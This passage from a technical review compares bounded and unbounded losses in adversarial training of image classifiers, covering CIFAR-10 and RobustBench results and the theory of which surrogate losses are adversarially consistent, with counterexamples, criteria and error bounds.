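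| FGSM-RS | 84.32 / 43.34 | 71.13 / 38.48 | 72.90 / 39.31 |

In PGD training, the quadratic loss raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowers accuracy on original images by 1.3 points. With the gradual change to cross-entropy, robust accuracy rises by 0.7 points and accuracy on original images by 1.3 points. Pang and colleagues had gained 1.0 point of robust accuracy with squared error. The two studies can reasonably be compared because their cross-entropy networks scored 48.33% and 48.39% under AutoAttack, and in this comparison the unbounded loss did at least as well as the bounded one.

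With FGSM-RS, which takes its single step from a random starting point, the quadratic loss lowered robust accuracy by almost five points and accuracy on original images by 13. You and Lee explain that this attack often produces poor training images, so the loss smooths the network's output in unhelpful places. They say every other method improved, although FGSM-PGI shows no gain under AutoAttack when the quadratic loss is used throughout. TRADES, which also has no cap, reached 50.16% in their experiments, slightly above the best result in the table.

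You and Lee attribute the gains to a flatter loss around each image. On 1,000 test images, they measured how sharply cross-entropy curves as the pixels change, and the average curvature was generally lower with the quadratic loss. Both the quadratic loss and the smooth adversarial losses directly limit how much an attack can move the logits. Squared error may have a related effect, since it gives the network little reason to make its logits large. Limiting how far the logits move is a more plausible common cause of the gains than a cap on the loss, though none of these experiments isolates it.

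These comparisons leave the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting largely untested. Pang, Awasthi, Mao, You and their colleagues all select a network saved before robust accuracy has fallen far, so their results would not show any advantage a bounded loss has late in training. A direct test would compare the best and last epochs for each loss, then repeat the experiment with a known share of wrong labels.

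### How much the loss matters on RobustBench

Differences of about one point are small compared with the gains from larger networks and more training images. Pang and colleagues raised their 70-layer network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.58% to 63.74% by replacing KL with squared error. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 66.10% with a network of the same size by using 100 million generated images instead of one million.

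Later papers have surpassed the 2022 results, but not by bounding the loss. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% at the same budget by training with TRADES on images from a better generator. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the figure to about 74% after studying how robustness depends on network size and on the quantity and quality of the generated images.

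## Which losses are consistent with the adversarial goal

Consistency theory, unlike experiments, assumes perfect training. A loss is consistent with the adversarial goal if reducing it to its minimum on attacked images also gives the classifier as few errors under attack as possible. With two classes, neither cross-entropy nor most of the bounded losses discussed so far can guarantee this for every data set.

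### What the guarantee requires

Adversarial training aims to minimise the attacked error, which is the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget. Like the ordinary error, it has no useful gradient for training, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable even without an attacker. Training therefore minimises a smoother loss instead, called a surrogate.

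The theory mostly covers two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The score $f(x)$ is the logit of class $+1$ minus that of class $-1$, and the classifier chooses $+1$ when the score is positive. The margin $m = y f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label, is positive when the classifier is right, and the true-class probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. A loss is a function $\varphi(m)$ of the margin, and cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The attacked loss is the average, over images, of the largest value that $\varphi$ takes within the budget.

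*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) defines a loss as adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of score functions that brings the attacked loss towards its minimum also brings the attacked error towards its minimum.

Without an attacker, consistency is easy to achieve. A convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at $m=0$ is negative, so cross-entropy is consistent.

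### A counterexample for every convex loss

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) shows that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the simplest version of the counterexample.

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that both are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is also the attacker's budget. An image's position is then independent of its label, so any classifier is wrong half the time even without an attack. A classifier that gives every image the same label does no worse under attack, because the attacker cannot change its answer. The lowest attainable attacked error is therefore 1/2.

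A classifier can also give every point a score of $1/n$ except the centre of the ball, which gets $-1/n$. Every point of the ball is within $\epsilon$ of the centre, so the attacker can move any image of class $+1$ there and make the classifier get it wrong. The classifier already gets images of class $-1$ wrong because their score is positive, except for an image exactly at the centre, which the attacker can move away. The attacked error is therefore 1 for every $n$, twice the attainable value.

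The attacker can fool this classifier on every image, because the worst margin is always $-1/n$. But the attacked loss is $\varphi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\varphi(0)$ as $n$ grows. If the loss is convex, no classifier can have a loss below $\varphi(0)$ on these data, because both labels are equally likely at every point and the average of $\varphi(m)$ and $\varphi(-m)$ is never below $\varphi(0)$. With cross-entropy and $n=100$, the attacked loss is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693.

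A score of exactly zero everywhere is harmless, because the classifier then always answers $-1$ and its error under attack is 1/2. Scores that are close to zero but differ in sign are harmful only under attack. Without an attack, every classifier is wrong half the time on these data, but an attacker can exploit two nearby points whose scores have opposite signs, however small those scores are.

The same failure occurs with a smooth score that has no isolated point at the centre. Let the score be $x_1/n$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate measured from the centre. The attacker can change $x_1$ by $\epsilon$ in either direction, which is enough to give the score the wrong sign on practically every image. The attacked error is again 1, and the attacked loss again approaches $\varphi(0)$. Limiting the classifier to smooth functions, or even to linear ones with an adjustable constant, therefore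 doesn't remove the counterexample.

Changing the decision threshold does remove it. If the classifier predicted $+1$ only for scores above $2/n$, it would give all of the first example's images the same label, and the attacked error would fall to 1/2. As Frank notes, Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses that relies on being free to choose the threshold.

### The criterion

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the counterexample shows the only way in which a loss can fail. They assume that the loss is continuous, never negative, never rises with the margin, and approaches zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

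$$\inf_m \; \frac{\varphi(m)+\varphi(-m)}{2} \;<\; \varphi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an image whose two labels are equally likely. It is written as an infimum because the average may only approach its lowest value as $m$ grows. The right side is the loss at a score of zero, which favors neither label. The loss is consistent if some nonzero score gives a lower average loss than a score of zero.

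The inequality says that, for some $m$,

$$\varphi(-m)-\varphi(0) \;<\; \varphi(0)-\varphi(m)$$

A loss is consistent with the adversarial goal only if, starting from a score of zero, moving to the wrong side adds less loss than moving equally far to the correct side removes. No convex loss meets this condition, because a convex loss is at least as steep on the wrong side, so the move there adds at least as much loss as the opposite move removes.

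A bounded loss $\varphi$ is consistent if its value at a score of zero is more than half its ceiling. This is because, as $m$ grows, $\varphi(m)$ goes to zero and $\varphi(-m)$ goes to the ceiling, so their average approaches half the ceiling.

The $\rho$-margin loss passes this test easily:

$$\varphi_\rho(m) = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1-m/\rho)\big)$$

The $\rho$-margin loss equals 1 for every margin at or below zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at $m=\rho$, and stays there. It meets the consistency condition because the average of its values at $\rho$ and $-\rho$ is 1/2, which is below its value of 1 at zero. The shifted sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$, also meets the condition. With $\tau=1$, its value at zero is 0.73, while the average of its values at $m$ and $-m$ approaches 0.5 as $m$ grows.

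The sigmoid loss fails without the shift because its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to 1, so their average is always 0.5 and never falls below the value at zero. The usual ramp loss, which has a ceiling of 2, fails for the same reason, since its average is always 1. The ramp loss passes with any ceiling from 1 up to but not including 2, and with a ceiling of 1 it is the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$.

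These failures follow from symmetry, the property that makes a loss exactly tolerant of evenly spread label noise. For two classes, symmetry means that $\varphi(m)+\varphi(-m)$ is constant, which makes the criterion impossible to satisfy. The ramp loss has only the guarantee for wrong labels when its ceiling is 2, and only the guarantee for attacked images when its ceiling is 1. In a later corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama likewise point out that symmetric losses tolerate label noise but fail their adversarial test.

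The proof that the criterion is sufficient treats the attack as a game. The attacker can move the images of both classes, each by at most $\epsilon$, so that the lowest ordinary loss on the moved data equals the lowest attacked loss on the original data. A sequence of classifiers that approaches the lowest attacked loss must then do two things:

- It must approach the lowest ordinary loss on the moved data.
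- It must make this way of moving the images as damaging, in the limit, as any other attack on the loss.

The error jumps at a score of zero, so the proof needs a further step to extend these facts from the loss to the error. When the criterion holds, a score near zero always gives a loss at least a fixed amount higher than the best score does, whatever the probabilities of the two labels. Almost none of the moved images can then keep a score near zero, so the jump does not affect the result.

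For the $\rho$-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the attacked error exceeds its minimum by no more than the attacked loss exceeds its own minimum. If training gets within 0.01 of the lowest attacked loss, the attacked error is within one percentage point of the best possible. The proof needs only the facts that this loss is never smaller than the error and that the two have the same minimum value.

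### The Lq loss and squared error

The criterion's authors do not apply it to the Lq loss, but the calculation is short. With two classes, changing the sign of the margin turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the average is

$$\frac{2-p^q-(1-p)^q}{2q}$$

A score of zero corresponds to $p=1/2$. When $q<1$, the function $p^q$ is concave, so $p^q+(1-p)^q$ is largest at $p=1/2$ and the average loss is smallest there. The Lq loss therefore fails, even though it is bounded. When $q=1$, it is the unshifted sigmoid loss and the average loss is constant, so it also fails. When $q>1$, the function $p^q$ is convex, so the average loss is largest at $p=1/2$ and the Lq loss passes.

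Squared error with two classes is $2(1-p)^2$, so its average is $(1-p)^2+p^2$. This is smallest at $p=1/2$, and squared error fails too.

The table gives the average of $\varphi(m)$ and $\varphi(-m)$ at three values of $m$. A loss passes if this average is lower for some $m$ than in the first column of numbers.

| Loss | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p$ near 1 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 1.204 | no limit | no |
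| Squared error | 0.500 | 0.820 | 1.000 | no |
| Lq, $q=0.7$ | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.714 | no |
| $1-p$ (Lq, $q=1$) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | no |
| Lq, $q=2$ | 0.375 | 0.295 | 0.250 | yes |
| Truncated Lq, $q=0.7$ | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.275 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=1$ | 0.731 | 0.596 | 0.500 | yes |
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho=1$ | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | yes |

A cap on the loss is thus not enough for adversarial consistency, which depends on how high the loss is, relative to its ceiling, at a score of zero, where the classifier is undecided. At $q=0.7$, the loss at zero is 0.549, or 38% of the ceiling of 1.43. At $q=2$, it is 75% of the ceiling.

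Zhang and Sabuncu's truncation makes the inconsistent Lq loss consistent. With the threshold at $p=0.5$, the truncated loss, like the $\rho$-margin loss, is at its maximum when the score is zero. Both losses have zero gradient for every misclassified image, which makes them hard to train with.

Exponents above 1 have a milder form of the same problem. At $q=2$, an image with $p=0.01$, about the value at the start of training with 100 classes, gets one ten-thousandth of the weight it gets under cross-entropy. The MAE gives such an image a hundred times more weight than that, and networks trained with it still failed to fit CIFAR-100. The exponents that are consistent in theory are therefore the ones least likely to let a network get close to the minimum.

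The criterion cannot be applied to guided complement entropy. That loss divides by $\log(K-1)$, which is zero for two classes.

### Data on which inconsistent losses still work

A loss that fails the criterion fails on at least one data distribution. In the counterexample, the classes are impossible to tell apart, unlike photographs of cats and trucks. Frank calls this case fairly atypical.

At the other extreme, some classifier gets every image right under every permitted attack, which is possible, for example, if images of different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Meunier and colleagues proved that in that case, any loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one. Frank also shows that the attacked error is at most the attacked loss divided by $\varphi(0)$, because every successfully attacked image has a loss of at least $\varphi(0)$.

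The same reasoning works with more than two classes, because a misclassified image has $p \le 1/2$. If the average attacked loss is 0.05, the attacked error is therefore at most 7.2% with cross-entropy and 9.1% with the Lq loss at $q=0.7$.

This may be the relevant case for image classification, since researchers choose the budget so that the correct class stays the same. But the bound is useful only when the attacked loss is close to zero. Even the best CIFAR-10 network in the previous section misclassified about a quarter of the attacked test images, so its cross-entropy averaged at least 0.18 over all the attacked images.

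Most data lie between these extremes. For distributions with a probability density, Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that a convex loss is adversarially consistent if and only if the optimal classifier under attack is unique up to degeneracy. This condition allows several classifiers to share the lowest possible attacked error, as long as any classifier that matches two of them wherever they agree also has that error. The theorem also covers squared error and the Lq loss with $q$ up to 1, because for them, too, the lowest average equals the value at zero.

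Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with means $-1$ and $1$, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the attack budget is below 1, half the distance between the means, the condition holds and a convex loss is consistent. With a budget of 0.5, a threshold at zero has an error of 30.9% under attack.

If the budget is 1 or more, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, so no classifier can achieve an attacked error below 50%. Always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ both achieve 50%. These two classifiers disagree at every point, so every other classifier counts as lying between them, and most of those have a higher attacked error. At a budget of 1.2, for example, the threshold at zero has an attacked error of 57.9%. The condition therefore fails, and convex losses are no longer consistent.

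A larger budget does not always cause this. If both classes have mean zero but different spreads, the condition holds for every budget. For some other distributions, it fails for every positive budget, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique.

The condition holds exactly when the attacker has an optimal attack that leaves practically no images where the two labels are equally likely. This explains its connection with the criterion, because for such images a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero.

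No one can currently check the condition for real images. Frank's examples have a single number as input, and the method used to find all optimal classifiers does not work in more dimensions. The distribution of real images is also unknown.

### How fast the error falls

Consistency describes only a limit, but training always stops short of the minimum. Frank's 2025 paper bounds the excess attacked error, the amount by which the attacked error exceeds its minimum, by a multiple of the excess attacked loss. For every adversarially consistent loss, the multiple is at most

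$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi(0)-C}$$

where $C$ is the lowest average from the criterion. For the Lq loss at $q=2$, the difference $\varphi(0)-C$ is 0.125 and the multiple is about 21. Being within 0.01 of the lowest loss then guarantees an error within 21 percentage points of the best. At $q=1.1$, the multiple is about 86, so a loss that barely passes has a very weak guarantee. These bounds are probably too pessimistic. For the $\rho$-margin loss the formula gives 5.2, while the direct proof gives 1.

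Losses that fail the criterion can have a bound of the same kind if the labels are clear enough. For example, if the probability of class $+1$ after an optimal attack is never between 25% and 75%, the multiple in the bound is about 20 for cross-entropy and 13 for the Lq loss at $q=0.7$. The two losses have different scales, so the smaller multiple does not mean that the Lq loss gives better classifiers. The multiple grows without limit as the excluded range around 50% shrinks.

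For data with no such gap, Frank proves a more complicated bound that depends on how many attacked images have nearly equal label probabilities. In the example with two equal normal distributions, this bound weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, where it fails. It is still unknown whether any of these bounds could be much tighter, or how many training images are needed to get near the minimum.

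### Calibration and linear classifiers

Earlier work studied calibration, a simpler property defined for one image at a time. A loss is calibrated if, for an image whose label is $+1$ with a given probability, a nearly minimal expected loss implies a nearly minimal expected error. In ordinary classification with no restriction on the classifier, calibration and consistency are equivalent. Under attack, calibration is necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient, because permitted changes can turn two nearby images into the same image, and the best scores for one can then conflict with those for the other.

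Bao and colleagues claimed that calibration implies consistency, but withdrew the claim after other researchers published a counterexample. Meunier and colleagues showed that shifted sigmoid and shifted ramp losses are calibrated under attack and conjectured that they are also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later confirmed the conjecture with their criterion.

Some papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues point out that, under this convention, convex losses are inconsistent even without an attacker. If a single image has both labels equally often, the average convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, where the error would be 1 instead of 1/2. The counterexample above does not depend on this convention, since none of its scores is zero.

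Bao and colleagues analysed linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. An attack with a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$ then lowers every margin by up to $\epsilon$, so an image is safe only if its margin is greater than $\epsilon$. No convex loss is calibrated for this problem. For a broad class of bounded losses that never rise with the margin, they proved that a loss is calibrated exactly when

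$$\varphi(\epsilon)+\varphi(-\epsilon) > \varphi(m)+\varphi(-m) \quad\text{for all } \epsilon < m \le 1$$

This criterion resembles the later one, but here a commitment to a class counts only if it is large enough that the attack cannot reverse it. A sigmoid loss meets this criterion with any positive shift, while a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 between margins of $-1$ and 1 needs a shift between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

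Convex losses can be calibrated if the labels are not too noisy. With a budget of 0.1, cross-entropy is calibrated if the probability of class $+1$ never falls between roughly 47.5% and 52.5%. For the hinge loss, any gap around 50% is enough.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 and a shift of 0.5 for every loss. The average error under attack across the nine pairs was 10.3% with the ramp loss, 11.4% with the hinge loss, 13.0% with the sigmoid loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. They conclude that the nonconvex losses, especially the ramp loss, do better.

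The averages only partly support this. The convex hinge loss beat the sigmoid loss, and the two convex losses are 17 points apart, while the hinge loss is much closer to both nonconvex losses. The ramp loss did best even though it does not meet the paper's corrected condition, which requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at a budget of 0.1. Calibration therefore does not explain the ranking.

### Guarantees for a limited set of classifiers

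Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem assumes that training can choose any measurable function, which includes practically every function one could write down. A neural network with a fixed design can represent only some of these functions. H-consistency bounds address this by comparing a classifier with the best one in a given set $H$, such as all networks of a certain design. They include a correction, the minimizability gap, because the set may contain no single classifier that is best for every image.

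The bounds of Mao and colleagues for ordinary errors, given earlier for the Lq loss with $q$ below 1, are of this kind. When $q$ is at least 1 and the minimizability gaps are zero, the excess error is at most $qK^q$ times the excess loss, without the square root that applies at smaller $q$. With ten classes and an excess loss of 0.0001, the bound on the excess error is 3.2 percentage points at $q=0.7$, 0.1 points at $q=1$ and 2 points at $q=2$. Raising $q$ to 1 or above gives a faster rate, but the factor $K^q$ also grows and can cancel the benefit.

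Adding a smoothness term to the loss gives H-consistency bounds for attacked images. This term is the penalty from the previous section on how much an attack can change the differences between logits.

The penalty alone does not remove the counterexample. Scores of $1/n$ and $-1/n$ differ by only $2/n$, so the penalty vanishes as $n$ grows. If the other term is cross-entropy on the original images, the total still approaches its minimum of 0.693 while the attacked error stays at 1. If that term is a $\rho$-margin loss instead, the total approaches 1. A constant, confident score achieves 1/2, so minimising the loss rules out the bad classifiers. The theory behind these methods uses a bounded margin loss, but training replaces it with an unbounded one, which removes the protection against the counterexample.
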